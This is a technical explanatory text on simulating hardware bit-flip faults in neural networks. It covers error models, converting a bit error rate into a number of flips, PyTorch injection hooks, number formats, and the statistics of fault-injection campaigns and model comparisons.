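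**Zeros and random values.** Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues derived these two error models from RTL simulations of a GPU. Nvidia GPUs run threads in groups of 32, and a single fault in the circuit that schedules them can corrupt the results of the whole group, so the researchers replaced the results in all 32 threads with zeros or random values. In a neutron beam, YOLOv3 misdetected objects at 8.66 times the rate produced by injecting single bit flips alone. Including these faults brought the misdetection rate under injection very close to the beam rate.

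Mahmoud and colleagues used random values between −1 and 1 in PyTorchFI, a much milder fault because it changes 0.5 to another number of ordinary size. Chen and colleagues offer both random values and bit flips in TensorFI because they make no assumption about how a fault inside an operation changes its output.

With **Gaussian noise**, the hook adds a random number from a bell curve to the correct value. If the standard deviation is 0.1, an activation of 0.5 stays between 0.3 and 0.7 about 95% of the time. This noise almost never produces the enormous values that an exponent flip does, so it is a poor substitute for bit flips in floating point.

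Tools sometimes use the same name for different error models. In *GoldenTransformer* (2025), the severity of a "bit-flip" fault is the probability of flipping a bit in a weight's fraction bits (mantissa). Such flips always leave a weight of 0.5 between 0.5 and 1. A model could look very resilient in this test but fail badly when flips can also hit the exponent.

Researchers can also take error patterns from hardware. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) used RTL simulation to find how permanent faults that escape the chip's own checks appear in tensors, and injected those patterns during training. It did not use independent bit flips because a hardware fault may not look like one by the time it reaches the software.

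### From a bit error rate to a number of flips

An experimenter can set a *bit error rate* (BER), the probability that any given bit flips, instead of choosing one fault site. *CREATE* (2026), a study of AI systems that plan and control a robot's actions, first applied a uniform BER to the outputs of eight-bit layers. This separates the algorithm's resilience from the details of a particular chip. The study then replaced the uniform rate with a lookup table to model the errors that occur when a chip runs at too low a voltage.

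The direct method is to draw a random number for every bit, as Ares does, but this is slow for large tensors. *MRFI* first works out how many errors to inject and then picks that many random positions. The simplest formula for the number of errors is

n = N × BER, rounded to a whole number

where N is the number of values in the tensor. This works well when n is large. But with 100,000 values and a BER of 10⁻⁶, the expected number is 0.1, which rounds to zero in every run. The experimenter would inject nothing and conclude that the model is perfectly resilient. As the BER rises, the number of faults stays at zero and then jumps to one, so the accuracy curve has steps that have nothing to do with the model.

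The solution is to draw the number at random:

n ~ Poisson(N × BER)

The Poisson distribution describes how many rare, independent events occur when there are many opportunities for them. With a mean of 0.1 faults per run, about 90.5% of runs have no fault, 9% have one and 0.5% have more. In *MRFI*'s tests, this method gave the same results as drawing a random number for every bit, while the rounded version showed jumps at low rates.

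Published error rates don't always use the same N. In *MRFI*'s formula, N is the number of values, while Hassan and Rehman use the total number of bits in the model. For a million FP32 weights, a rate of 10⁻⁶ means one flip by the first definition and 32 by the second. *Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training* (Vinck, Jonckers and colleagues, 2025) counts all the vulnerable bits in one forward pass, including temporary results. Anyone comparing accuracy curves from different studies needs to convert the rates to the same definition first.

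### Writing a custom error model

*MRFI* divides an injection into four parts, which users can replace separately. The *quantizer* converts the tensor to integers before the injection and back afterwards, but users leave it out for floating-point models. The *selector* takes the tensor's shape and returns the positions to corrupt. The *error model* takes the original values and returns corrupted ones. The *observer* records values inside the network or compares them with those from a clean run.

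The same division works in an ordinary forward hook. The code below simulates bit flips in eight-bit activations at a given BER. It is plain PyTorch for a model on a CPU and does not use MRFI's functions.

```python
import torch

scale = 1 / 128                      # size of one integer step
ber = 1e-6                           # chance that a given bit flips
masks = torch.tensor([1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, -128], dtype=torch.int8)
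changed = []                         # the observer's record

def quantize(x):                     # quantizer
    return (x / scale).round().clamp(-128, 127).to(torch.int8)

def select(shape):                   # selector: which values to corrupt
    n_values = shape.numel()
    n = torch.poisson(torch.tensor(n_values * 8 * ber))
    return torch.randint(n_values, (int(n),))

def flip_one_bit(values):            # error model: what happens to them
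    return values ^ masks[torch.randint(8, values.shape)]

def inject(module, inputs, output):  # the forward hook
    clean = quantize(output).flatten()
    faulty = clean.clone()
    sites = select(faulty.shape)
    faulty[sites] = flip_one_bit(faulty[sites])
    changed.append((faulty != clean).sum().item())   # observer
    return (faulty * scale).reshape(output.shape)    # back to real values
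```

To try another error model, the user rewrites only `flip_one_bit`. Returning `torch.zeros_like(values)` sets the chosen values to zero, and returning `values | 64` imitates a bit stuck at 1. Simulating a permanent fault also requires a selector that returns the same positions every time.

The quantizer changes the output even if no bit flips, because it rounds every activation and cuts off values outside −1 to 0.99. The clean run therefore needs the same hook with `ber = 0`. If the experimenter compares faulty runs with the original floating-point model instead, some of the changed answers will come from rounding. The scale also has to fit the layer, so an observer can record the smallest and largest activations before the campaign starts.

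In *MRFI*, users make these choices in a configuration file. A short version applies one setting to many layers. The tool expands this into a tree that mirrors the model's nested modules, where users can adjust each layer. They can also change the settings between runs with a Python loop, for example to step through a series of error rates.

A test in *MRFI* shows that the choice of observer matters. It flipped one bit in the first layer of the image classifier VGG-11 and averaged the effects over 10,000 images. The number of altered activations grew from layer to layer until nearly all activations in the last layers differed from the clean run. Yet accuracy stayed at 76.49% after activation flips and fell only to 76.34% after weight flips. The root-mean-square error (RMSE), which measures the size of the changes, was a better guide to accuracy because it stayed fairly steady across the layers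 and was much larger for weight faults.

### What experiments found about bits and formats

Most of the arithmetic above matches results from whole networks. In 2023, *MRFI* injected random errors into each bit position of VGG-11. In FP16, the high exponent bits were very sensitive, the sign bit was less so, and the fraction bits hardly mattered. In 3.13, a fixed-point format with three bits before the binary point and 13 after it, sensitivity rose steadily from the lowest bit to the highest, as expected if each bit is worth twice the one below it.

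The same study compared number formats by flipping bits in the weights of VGG16 at increasing bit error rates. With the fixed-point formats 2.12 and 3.13, the share of wrong answers rose markedly at a bit error rate of about 10⁻⁶. FP32 tolerated fewer errors than these formats, and integer quantization with a separate range for each layer tolerated the most.

Separate ranges also worked better in tests on ResNet18. With one fixed-point setting for the whole network, bit flips did more damage in every layer, and the damage varied widely between layers. This is probably because a single setting has to cover the largest numbers anywhere in the network. In a layer with small numbers, the top bits then go unused, and flipping one produces a value far outside the layer's normal range.

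*MRFI* also reports that larger scale factors generally made ResNet less tolerant of faults. That result makes sense if the factor is the size of an integer step, because each flip then causes a larger change. But the paper's formula multiplies the real value by the factor before rounding, so a larger factor should make the steps smaller. Readers using this result should check how the code defines the factor.

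In the first three layers of VGG-11, sensitivity varied more between channels (feature maps) of the same layer than between layers. An engineer who can protect only part of a network might therefore do better to choose individual channels than whole layers.

Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, ran similar tests on language models with their tool LLMFI, which uses forward hooks for activations and pre-hooks for weights. In one test, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini scored 84.00% without injected faults on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The researchers then flipped bit 14, the top exponent bit in FP16, in an activation while the model was reading the prompt. Accuracy fell to 62.79%, roughly what a model would score by always answering yes.

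Flips in the other 15 positions gave scores between 80.46% and 92.89%. The highest is almost nine points above the clean score, and a random fault is very unlikely to improve a model that much, so the differences among these positions are hard to interpret. But the drop at bit 14 is much larger, and it also appeared in two other language models and on a second set of questions.

The importance of bit 14 may also explain why two flips do more damage than one. Over 13 sets of tasks, the clean Phi model averaged 65.5%. One random flip in a weight lowered the average to 63.97%, and two flips in the same weight lowered it to 61.92%. Two random flips therefore caused slightly more than twice the drop of one, and they are also twice as likely to include bit 14.

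Huang and colleagues ranked quantized integers as the most resilient format, followed by FP16, FP32 and bfloat16. They attribute bfloat16's weakness to its large exponent field. That explains why it ranked below FP16, but not why it ranked below FP32, which also has eight exponent bits. The reason is probably that the exponent takes up 8 of 16 bits in bfloat16 and 8 of 32 in FP32, so a random flip is twice as likely to hit the exponent in bfloat16. *MPGemmFI* (2023) used a similar argument to predict that bfloat16 would show the largest errors.

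If so, whether FP32 or bfloat16 appears more resilient depends on how the experimenter counts faults. LLMFI injects one flip per trial in every format. At an equal BER, an FP32 model receives twice as many flips as a bfloat16 model, and each number has the same chance of an exponent error in both, so FP32's advantage should largely disappear. *Harden Deep Neural Networks Against Fault Injections Through Weight Scaling* (2024) found FP16 more resilient than FP32 in four image classifiers at a BER of 10⁻³, but part of that gap may come from FP32 receiving twice as many flips. Hassan and Rehman avoided this problem by injecting the same number of faults into 32-bit and 16-bit versions of a model.

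Integers limit how extreme a bit flip can be, and the flips that change a model's answer are mostly the extreme ones. A typical flip, however, has more effect on an eight-bit integer than on an FP32 number. Most of the 32 bits in FP32 belong to the fraction, where a flip usually does nothing noticeable, while flipping any of several bits in the integer causes a visible change. *BitFlipScope* (2025) used an eight-bit version of the language model LLaMA 3.2 3B on the grounds that quantization amplifies faults, because each bit carries more of the value when there are fewer bits. *The Weight of a Bit* (2026), which studied faults caused by electromagnetic pulses, attributes the difference between the formats mainly to the range of values they can represent, not just to the number of bits. The tests by *MRFI* and Huang and colleagues support this view, at least as long as the shared scale is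 intact.

### Matching the format on the chip

Researchers often run a model in FP32 in PyTorch, although the finished product will use eight-bit integers. A bit flip in an FP32 activation can change 0.5 to 1.7 × 10³⁸, which the product's eight-bit activations cannot represent, so the result does not describe the product. *MRFI* criticises many earlier tools for leaving the quantization unclear, which biases their results.

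Simulated quantization avoids this, but it has to cover every number format the chip uses. An eight-bit accelerator typically multiplies eight-bit numbers and adds the products in a 32-bit *accumulator*. Vinck and colleagues built a PyTorch tool that quantizes a layer's inputs, weights and outputs to eight bits, and its bias (the offset b) and accumulator to 32 bits. At each of these five places, the tool converts the values to integers, flips bits, and converts them back. In two small image classifiers, the 32-bit parts were more sensitive than the eight-bit parts at the same fault rate.

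In the running example, if inputs and weights both have a scale of 1/128, the accumulator has a scale of 1/16,384 and holds 0.5 as 8,192, which needs only the lowest 14 of the 32 bits. Flipping any of the other 18 produces a value outside the output's range, so the final conversion to eight bits cuts it off at 0.99 or −1. More than half of all possible flips in the accumulator therefore push the output to one end of its range, changing it by at least 0.49. In the eight-bit version of 0.5, only flips in the top two bits, a quarter of the possible flips, cause a change that large.

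Floating-point chips can mix formats in the same way. According to *MPGemmFI*, the matrix instruction it tested on Nvidia GPUs multiplies numbers in a lower precision and adds the products in FP32. If such a sum is 0.5 and its top exponent bit flips, it becomes 1.7 × 10³⁸. Converting that to FP16 gives infinity, because the largest finite FP16 number is 65,504. A forward hook on the layer receives only the converted output. Flipping any single bit of 0.5 in FP16 gives at most 32,768, so the experimenter has to inject infinity explicitly to reproduce this fault.

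## How is a campaign run, and how many injections are enough?

A hook and an error model produce one fault. Estimating a model's resilience takes a campaign of thousands of faults and a rule for which outcomes count as failures. The number of injections needed depends mostly on how rare those failures are and how precisely the experimenter wants to measure their rate.

### Preparing the fault list

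Gräfe and colleagues developed PyTorchALFI, an extension of PyTorchFI that handles a campaign from start to finish. The user first fixes the model, the test data and the number format, so that only the faults can change the results. A language model also has to use greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at every step, because otherwise its text could vary without any fault. The choice of images also affects the results. When *MRFI* injected faults at different positions in ResNet18's feature maps, those near the centre usually caused larger output errors, perhaps because most ImageNet photographs show their subject in the middle.

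The next step is to run the model without faults. For each image, PyTorchALFI stores the five highest-scoring classes, their probabilities and the true label. Doing these clean runs twice is worthwhile because any difference between the two sets of results must come from something other than a fault, and the campaign would count such differences as corruption.

PyTorchALFI draws all the faults before it injects any, and stores them in a matrix with one column per fault. For an activation fault, the rows give the image's place in the batch, the layer, the channel, the depth (for three-dimensional convolutions), the height, the width, and either a bit position or a replacement value. The number of faults to prepare is

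n = images × runs × faults per image

where a run is one pass through the data set. With 10,000 images, five runs and one fault per image, the matrix has 50,000 columns.

For weight faults, the user also chooses whether each fault lasts for one image, one batch or one *epoch* (a full pass through the data). With 10,000 images, changing the fault for every image tests 10,000 faults once each, while keeping one fault for the whole epoch tests a single fault 10,000 times.

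How the tool picks a layer can bias the result. If every layer is equally likely to be picked, a number in a small layer is much more likely to be corrupted than one in a large layer. PyTorchALFI can instead pick each layer in proportion to its share of the model's weights or activations, which gives every number the same chance.

In *SENTRY*, a study of two vision transformers, Bhaduri, Taheri and colleagues (2026) chose where to inject each fault by picking a weight tensor at random and then a number inside it. The final normalisation layer of their smaller model, ViT-Tiny, holds 384 of the 5.5 million parameters but two of the roughly 150 tensors in a standard ViT-Tiny. It would therefore receive about 190 times as many faults as it would if every parameter were equally likely to be picked. This probably had little effect on the overall failure rate, because nearly all failures came from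 the top exponent bit, whichever layer it was in.

### Injecting, comparing and classifying

PyTorchALFI can run the clean model, the faulty model and a protected version of the faulty model together on the same images, with the same faults in both faulty versions. The experimenter can then check whether a protection, such as a limit on activation values, repaired a particular error. In one example, flipping a single exponent bit in the weights of an unprotected VGG-16 produced a silent error rate of 11.8%. If the weights were in FP32 and flips in the other 24 bits were harmless, the rate over all 32 bits would be about 3%.

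PyTorchALFI saves the fault matrix and the settings. After the campaign, it also saves the value of each corrupted number before and after the injection. Other researchers can use these files to repeat the campaign or inject the same faults into an altered model.

Most campaigns inject one fault per run. *Avoiding Pitfalls in Fault-Injection Based Comparison of Program Susceptibility to Soft Errors* (Schirmeier, Borchert and Spinczyk, 2015) justifies this with a calculation for a program that uses one mebibyte of memory for one second. At error rates measured in real memory chips, the chance of one bit flip is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹³ and the chance of two is about 9 × 10⁻²⁷. The argument does not apply to memory at very low voltage, where many bits may flip, or to a permanent defect that corrupts many results.

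The last step is to sort the outcomes into categories. Bhaduri and colleagues flipped one random bit in ViT-Tiny's FP32 weights 16,538 times. After each flip, they measured the model's accuracy on 1,000 satellite images in ten classes. The fault-free model scored 97.9% on the full test set.

| Outcome | Flips | Share |
|---|---|---|
| NaN or infinity during the run | 98 | 0.59% |
| Accuracy below 20% | 352 | 2.13% |
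| Accuracy between 20% and 50% | 15 | 0.09% |
| Smaller drop, but beyond the tolerance | 20 | 0.12% |
| Drop within the tolerance | 234 | 1.41% |
| No drop | 15,819 | 95.65% |

The researchers counted the first four rows as failures, 485 in all, or 2.93%. Very few flips had an intermediate effect. Most had no noticeable effect, and 93% of those that caused a failure left the model practically useless.

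### What each measure hides

Different measures can give very different figures for the same fault. Suppose a model classifies 800 of 1,000 images correctly in the clean run. With a fault, 10 correct answers become wrong, 6 wrong answers become correct, and 9 wrong answers change to another wrong class. Accuracy falls by 0.4 percentage points, but 1.25% of the originally correct answers become wrong and 2.5% of all answers change.

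| Measure | Calculation | Result | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 change | 25 / 1,000 | 2.5% | Whether the changes did any harm |
| SDC rate over correct inputs | 10 / 800 | 1.25% | Changes to answers that were already wrong |
| Accuracy drop | 80.0% − 79.6% | 0.4 points | Gains and losses that cancel out |
| Relative accuracy degradation | 0.4 / 80.0 | 0.5% | Cancelled changes, and the accuracy the model started from |

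Published SDC rates usually count only some of the silent differences in the output. *Fault injection analysis of Real NVP normalising flow model* (2025), a study of a model that detects anomalies in satellites, counts only inputs that the model classified correctly in the clean run. To compare models, it reports a relative rate, which uses each model's own correct inputs, and an absolute rate, which uses one fixed set of inputs for all models. The relative rate may make a less accurate model look more resilient, because the inputs it classifies correctly are probably the easier ones.

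The smallest accuracy drop a campaign can detect also depends on the size of the test set. Bhaduri and colleagues used 128 images per fault for their larger model, ViT-Small, so they could not detect drops smaller than 0.8 points. They recorded no effect for 96.73% of flips in ViT-Small, compared with 95.65% in ViT-Tiny. Part of that difference may come from the smaller test set.

The root-mean-square error (RMSE) can also be calculated for the model's final outputs:

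RMSE = √(average of (faulty output − clean output)²)

Root-mean-square error (RMSE) detects changes too small to alter the model's answer, so each injection provides more information. *MRFI* cites the HarDNN project, which needed only a tenth as many injections when it replaced accuracy with similar measures. But RMSE doesn't measure the probability of failure, because a fault that greatly raises the winning class's score produces a large RMSE without changing the answer.

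NaN and infinite values make RMSE meaningless, so they need a separate count. Gräfe and colleagues treat them as detected errors, while Bhaduri and colleagues include them among the model's failures, so the same fault would fall into different categories in the two studies. A count of NaN and infinite values omits enormous finite values and doesn't show whether the model's answer changed.

### How many injections give a useful estimate?

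Suppose each of n injections independently causes a critical error with the same probability p. The estimated rate then varies from one campaign to the next with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). For large n, the estimate falls within t standard deviations of the true value in 95% of campaigns if t is 1.96, and in 99% if t is 2.58. If e is the largest acceptable error, then e = t√(p(1 − p)/n), and solving for n gives

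n = t² · p(1 − p) / e²

The experimenter does not know p in advance. The product p(1 − p) is largest when p is 0.5, so using that value gives a large enough sample for any p. For a margin of 0.5 percentage points at 95% confidence, n = 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.005², or about 38,400.

A model has a limited number of possible faults, N, and an experimenter who never repeats a fault needs slightly fewer injections. Leveugle, Calvez and colleagues (2009), in *Statistical Fault Injection*, brought this calculation into the field at a time when, according to them, published campaigns never stated the confidence in their results. The formula is

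n = N / (1 + e²(N − 1) / (t² · p(1 − p)))

ResNet-20, a small image classifier, has 268,346 FP32 weights. Each has 32 bits that could stick at 0 or at 1, which makes 17,174,144 possible permanent faults. For a margin of error of one percentage point at 99% confidence, the simple formula gives 16,641 injections and the finite-population formula gives 16,625. For larger models the two results are almost identical, so a model with a billion weights needs hardly more injections than ResNet-20.

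A campaign can meet its target margin and still be useless. *Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions* chose a margin of 0.5, presumably in percentage points, at 95% confidence for its application-level injections. If the true SDC rate is 0.1%, an estimate within 0.5 points could be anything from zero to 0.6%. To measure a rate of 0.1% to within 0.02 points, the experimenter needs

n = 1.96² × 0.001 × 0.999 / 0.0002² ≈ 96,000

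The margin achieved is usually smaller than the one planned, because p is rarely near 0.5. At a true rate of 0.1%, 38,400 injections would produce about 38 critical errors and a margin of 0.03 points. Bhaduri and colleagues planned for a margin of one point at 99% confidence and achieved 0.34 points. Experimenters should therefore recalculate the margin from the results and report it.

Comparing two models takes more injections than a wide margin might suggest. For a test at the usual 5% significance level with 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the given size, the number per model is

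n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Distinguishing a rate of 0.8% from one of 1.0% therefore takes about 35,000 injections per model. But these rates describe the effect of a single fault, and faults may not occur equally often in models of different sizes.

If one model is a protected copy of the other, a saved fault list can let the experimenter compare them with far fewer injections. The experimenter injects the same faults into both models and analyzes only the faults whose outcomes differ. If the protection prevents a fifth of the critical errors and causes no new ones, about 4,000 faults are enough to detect a drop in the critical error rate from 1.0% to 0.8% with the same statistical power. The campaign must be larger if the protection also causes new errors.

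A small campaign that finds no failures can be misleading. If none of n injections fails, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large. Bhaduri and colleagues assumed a failure rate of 0.1% for flips in the fraction bits of ViT-Tiny, so the sample-size formula gave only five injections per bit. None failed, but five injections without a failure are compatible with a true rate of up to 45% for a single bit. Together, the 23 fraction bits had no failures in 115 injections, which puts the limit at about 2.6%. The researchers advise caution about these small samples. They later made 4,600 such injections in ViT-Small without a failure, which puts the limit for that model at about 0.07%.

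### Repeated injections on one image

The formulas assume that the injections are independent, which they aren't if the experimenter keeps reusing the same few images. Most faults can't change the model's answer when one class scores far above the rest, but a small error can when the top two scores are nearly equal. If a campaign injects 500 faults into each of 100 images, the result therefore depends heavily on how many of those images have nearly equal top scores.

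Statisticians describe the loss of information with a *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of injections per image and ρ is the correlation between outcomes on the same image. With 500 injections per image and a correlation of only 0.02, the design effect is about 11. The campaign's 50,000 injections then give about as much precision as 4,600 independent ones, and the true margin of error is more than three times as wide as the one from the simple formula.

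Drawing a new image at random for each injection avoids the problem. If there are too few images for that, the experimenter can estimate the margin by *bootstrapping*, which means repeatedly drawing whole images with replacement from the campaign, each with all its injections, and recalculating the rate each time.

With weight faults, it is similarly a mistake to count each image as a separate trial. If one corrupted weight is tested on 10,000 images, all 10,000 answers depend on the same fault, which may ruin nearly every answer or none. In *An Effective Iterative Statistical Fault Injection Methodology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ruospo, Sonza Reorda and colleagues (2025) ran all 10,000 test images for every fault and treated each fault as a single trial. Their margins account for the random choice of faults but not the choice of images, so another set of images could give a different rate.

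### Separate estimates for layers and bits

A sample large enough to assess a whole model may be far too small to assess its individual layers. *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections* (Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this with ResNet-20. If 16,625 faults are spread evenly over the network, only 27 land in the first layer. If 1% of faults in that layer are critical, the margin of error at 99% confidence is about five percentage points, so the sample cannot show whether the layer is unusually weak.

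The 2023 paper compared four sampling plans with an exhaustive campaign of all 17,174,144 permanent weight faults, which took about 37 days. Each plan was designed for a margin of error of one percentage point at 99% confidence.

| Where the plan applies the formula | Injections | Average margin per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 16,625 | 1.57 points |
| Each layer | 307,650 | 0.19 points |
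| Each bit position in each layer, assuming p = 0.5 | 4,885,760 | 0.06 points |
| Each bit position in each layer, estimating p beforehand | 207,837 | 0.08 points |

To estimate p beforehand, the researchers calculated the average change in the weights from flipping each bit and rescaled the result to between 0 and 0.5. Bits that hardly change a weight therefore get very few injections. This plan needed about 4% as many injections as the one that assumed p = 0.5 throughout, and its estimates were still close to the results of exhaustive injection.

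### Choosing later injections from earlier results

The method in the 2025 paper starts with a small sample and uses the result to calculate how many more injections are needed. In one example on ResNet-20, 670 injections gave a critical rate of 1.32% with a margin of 1.14 points. With 1.32% in place of 50%, the formula gave 206 more injections. The combined estimate was 1.28% with a margin of 0.98 points, and the true rate from the exhaustive campaign was 1.16%. The one-step method would have needed 16,625 injections. For a margin of 0.1 points, the new method needed about 70,000 injections on average instead of 1.5 million.

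A campaign can stop too early when failures are rare. If the first sample contains no failures, the estimated margin is zero and the campaign ends. For a target margin of 0.1 points, the method starts with about 1,850 injections. If the true failure rate is 0.15%, there is a 6% chance that none of these injections causes a failure. The estimated rate would then be zero, which misses the true rate by more than the target allows, despite the stated confidence of 99%. It would be sensible to also require a minimum number of observed failures before stopping.

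*ISimDL* (2023) uses importance sampling, which concentrates injections where large effects are expected. The outcomes must then be weighted to correct for the uneven sampling. If the top exponent bit of an FP32 number receives half of all injections, instead of the 1 in 32 it would receive under uniform sampling, each failure there should count as one sixteenth of a failure.

Leaving out such weights can change the results considerably. Schirmeier and colleagues studied campaigns that group equivalent memory faults and inject only one from each group. In their test programs, the estimated share of harmless faults was off by 9 to 33 percentage points when every group counted equally, regardless of size.

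### TreeFI: sampling by value

TreeFI, the method of Bires and colleagues, needs fewer injections because it takes account of the original value, which can determine whether a bit flip is harmless or disastrous. It first runs the model without faults and records how often each value occurs in every layer. Then, for each layer and bit position, it uses a *regression tree*, a simple algorithm that repeatedly splits the range of values where the effect of flipping the bit changes most. Within each resulting interval, flipping the bit causes a similar change. In the tests, this step produced at most about 15 intervals per layer and bit and needed no fault injections.

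The effect of flipping bit 30, the top exponent bit in FP32, depends on the activation's value. The flip turns 0 into 2.0, turns values between 0 and 2 into enormous numbers, infinity or NaN, and shrinks values of 2 or more almost to zero. In a layer that follows a ReLU, 50% of the activations might be exactly 0, 45% between 0 and 2, and 5% at least 2. A sample that ignores the values would mix these three cases.

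TreeFI gives each interval k a risk score r between 0 and 1, which serves as a rough guess at its failure rate. The score is 0.5 when the typical change is γ times the largest clean value in the layer, and rises towards 1 for larger changes. The user chooses γ, which is 10 in the main activation tests. The number of injections in each interval is then

n_k ∝ W_k · √(r_k(1 − r_k))

where W_k is the share of the layer's values in that interval. The square root is the standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome with probability r_k. Common intervals with uncertain outcomes therefore get the most injections, and those with a score close to 0 or 1 get few.

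After the injections, TreeFI combines the measured failure rates p_k of the intervals according to how common they are:

p = Σ W_k · p_k

If faults in the three intervals of the example change the answer in 1%, 60% and 2% of trials, the failure rate for bit 30 in this layer is 0.50 × 0.01 + 0.45 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.02, or 27.6%.

To test TreeFI, Bires and colleagues ran an exhaustive campaign of 9,437,184 activation faults in ResNet8, using 5,000 test images. They compared TreeFI with the one-step method from 2023, which estimates p beforehand, and the iterative method from 2025. All three methods targeted a margin of error of one percentage point at 99% confidence.

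| Model | One-step | Iterative | TreeFI (γ = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet8 | 740,354 | 979,021 | 34,934 |
| RepVGG-A0 | 1,812,919 | 2,173,770 | 103,552 |
| DeiT-Tiny | 1,664,695 | Too slow to run | 34,816 |
| DeiT-Small | 1,749,489 | Too slow to run | 24,254 |
| DeiT-Base | 1,781,928 | Too slow to run | 26,970 |

On ResNet8, TreeFI took 28 minutes, compared with more than seven hours for the one-step method and nine and a half hours for the iterative one. TreeFI and the exhaustive campaign identified the same bits and layers as the most vulnerable. All three methods had average errors below one point, and TreeFI's errors were smaller in the most failure-prone layers and for bit 30. On average over the five models, TreeFI needed 44.9 times fewer injections than the one-step method.

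The better accuracy seems to come mainly from the weighting. When Bires and colleagues applied the same weights to the one-step results for DeiT-Tiny, the estimates matched TreeFI's. An experimenter with results from a conventional campaign could therefore improve them by reweighting them, without new injections, if the original values were recorded.

The savings depend partly on γ. With γ = 1, TreeFI needed 100,046 injections on ResNet8, nearly three times as many as with γ = 10. A larger γ lowers the risk scores, which reduces both the predicted number of failures and the calculated sample size. If the scores are wrong, the sample may be too small to achieve the stated margin.

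Bires and colleagues checked 88 combinations of γ and a second setting, the sharpness, which controls how abruptly the risk score rises from 0 to 1. Sixty of them stayed within one point of the exhaustive result for every layer and bit, including all those with a sharpness of 3 or less, and the main tests used 2. They also repeated the ResNet8 campaign 15 times with different random seeds, but they give no figure in the text for the spread between runs. These checks cover one small model, and the larger models have no exhaustive result to compare against.

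TreeFI reduces the number of injections less for weight faults, because weights vary less than activations and value intervals are less informative. With γ = 20, it needed 6.4 to 17.9 times fewer injections than the one-step method on ResNet8 and on parts of RepVGG-A0 and DeiT-Tiny. On average, its estimates differed from those of the two older methods by at most 0.044 percentage points. That is small compared with the one-point target, but would be a large error for a layer whose true failure rate is 0.1%.

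## How are models compared, and what have comparisons of image models found?

If 1% of injected faults change one model's answer and 0.5% change another's, the difference may come entirely from the two campaigns injecting different faults or counting failures differently. Even if the campaigns were identical, the second model could fail more often in use if it is larger, because more faults usually occur in a larger model.

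### What has to be the same

A fair comparison uses the same error model, number format, eligible layers, inputs and outcome measure for both models. A mismatch in any of these can outweigh a real difference between the models. For example, *Zero Memory Overhead Approach for Protecting Vision Transformer Parameters* (2025) flipped random bits in the FP32 weights of several vision transformers, but never the top exponent bit, to avoid persistent NaNs and infinities. Bhaduri and colleagues also flipped bits in the FP32 weights of vision transformers, and nearly all the failures they found came from the top exponent bit, so comparing failure rates across the two studies would be meaningless.

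Eligible layers are harder to match because architectures use different kinds of layers. Hooking only convolutions would leave a vision transformer almost untested. Hooking every layer that has weights is fairer, but it still misses the multiplications of activations by other activations in a transformer's attention step, which often have no module of their own.

The faults also need to be spread over those layers in the same way for every model, because giving each layer the same number of faults makes a model whose weak spots are in its large layers look more resilient.

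Two models being compared should process the same images and choose among the same classes. A model may look more resilient on an easier task, because with ten classes, fewer scores are close to the top one than with 1,000. Each campaign also needs enough injections to make the margin of error smaller than the difference between the models.

### Failures per fault and failures per inference

The chance that a model fails while processing one image depends on how many faults it suffers as well as on its failure rate per fault. Shah, Xue and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing and Improving the Resilience of Accelerators in Autonomous Robots*, give the usual formula for a circuit:

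FIT = Σ Sᵢ × SDCᵢ × FIT_raw

FIT is the number of failures per billion hours. Sᵢ is the storage in component i, in megabits, SDCᵢ is the probability that a fault there affects the output, and FIT_raw is the rate of faults per megabit.

The same reasoning works for the fault sites in a model. Suppose site i suffers a fault with probability qᵢ during one inference, and such a fault changes the answer with probability pᵢ. If the sites fail independently, the probability of a wrong answer is 1 − Π(1 − qᵢpᵢ). For very small qᵢ this is almost exactly

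P(failure per inference) ≈ Σ qᵢpᵢ

The sum leaves out the chance of two faults in one inference, which is negligible. Even a single fault is rare. *Single-Event Upset Analysis of a Systolic Array based Deep Neural Network Accelerator* (2024) estimates 2.82 × 10⁻⁷ upsets per flip-flop per day in geostationary orbit. At that rate, a chip with a million flip-flops that takes 10 milliseconds per image would average one upset in about 30 million images.

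If every site has the same fault probability q, the sum becomes N × q × p, where N is the number of sites and p is the average failure rate from a campaign that picks sites uniformly. Suppose model A has 1 million activations and fails on 1% of faults, while model B has 10 million and fails on 0.5%. With q = 10⁻¹², the failure probabilities per inference are

A: 10⁶ × 10⁻¹² × 0.01 = 1 × 10⁻⁸

B: 10⁷ × 10⁻¹² × 0.005 = 5 × 10⁻⁸

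A single fault is half as likely to make model B fail as model A, but B fails five times as often per inference. This five-to-one ratio is the same for any small fault rate q, so the experimenter can compare the models without knowing the true rate.

An engineer choosing a model for a camera that classifies 30 images a second needs the failure rate per inference. The failure rate per fault is more useful for studying how well an architecture tolerates errors. It also determines the number of failures per hour if the chip is always busy and faults occur at a fixed rate. Suppose a fault is half as likely to cause a failure in model B as in model A, but B takes ten times as long per image. If both run continuously, B has half as many failures per hour but classifies only a tenth as many images.

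Assuming that every activation has the same fault rate is a simplification. A value held in a buffer until the end of a skip connection is exposed to faults for longer than one the chip uses immediately. Weights may stay in memory for much longer. If a program loads them once and then classifies 1,000 images, a bit flip halfway through leaves the affected weight wrong for the last 500. Without error correction, the number of failures from weight faults therefore depends on how often the program reloads the weights.

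The chip's design also matters. *Thales* calculates the fault probability of a variable as the product of the probabilities that the fault occurs while a given layer is running, that it hits a given type of flip-flop, and that it hits this variable among those of that type. A layer that takes half the running time but produces a tenth of the activations therefore receives half the faults, whereas an injector that picks activations uniformly would give it a tenth.

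*Characterizing Soft-Error Resiliency in Arm's Ethos-U55 Embedded Machine Learning Accelerator* (Tyagi, Jeyapaul and colleagues, 2024) converts results per fault into failure rates per inference for a commercial chip. The strictest automotive safety level allows ten failures per billion hours for a whole chipset. The researchers assigned 12% of this limit, or 1.2 failures per billion hours, to the smallest version of the accelerator, in proportion to its area. At 0.3 milliseconds per inference, this is 10⁻¹⁶ failures per inference.

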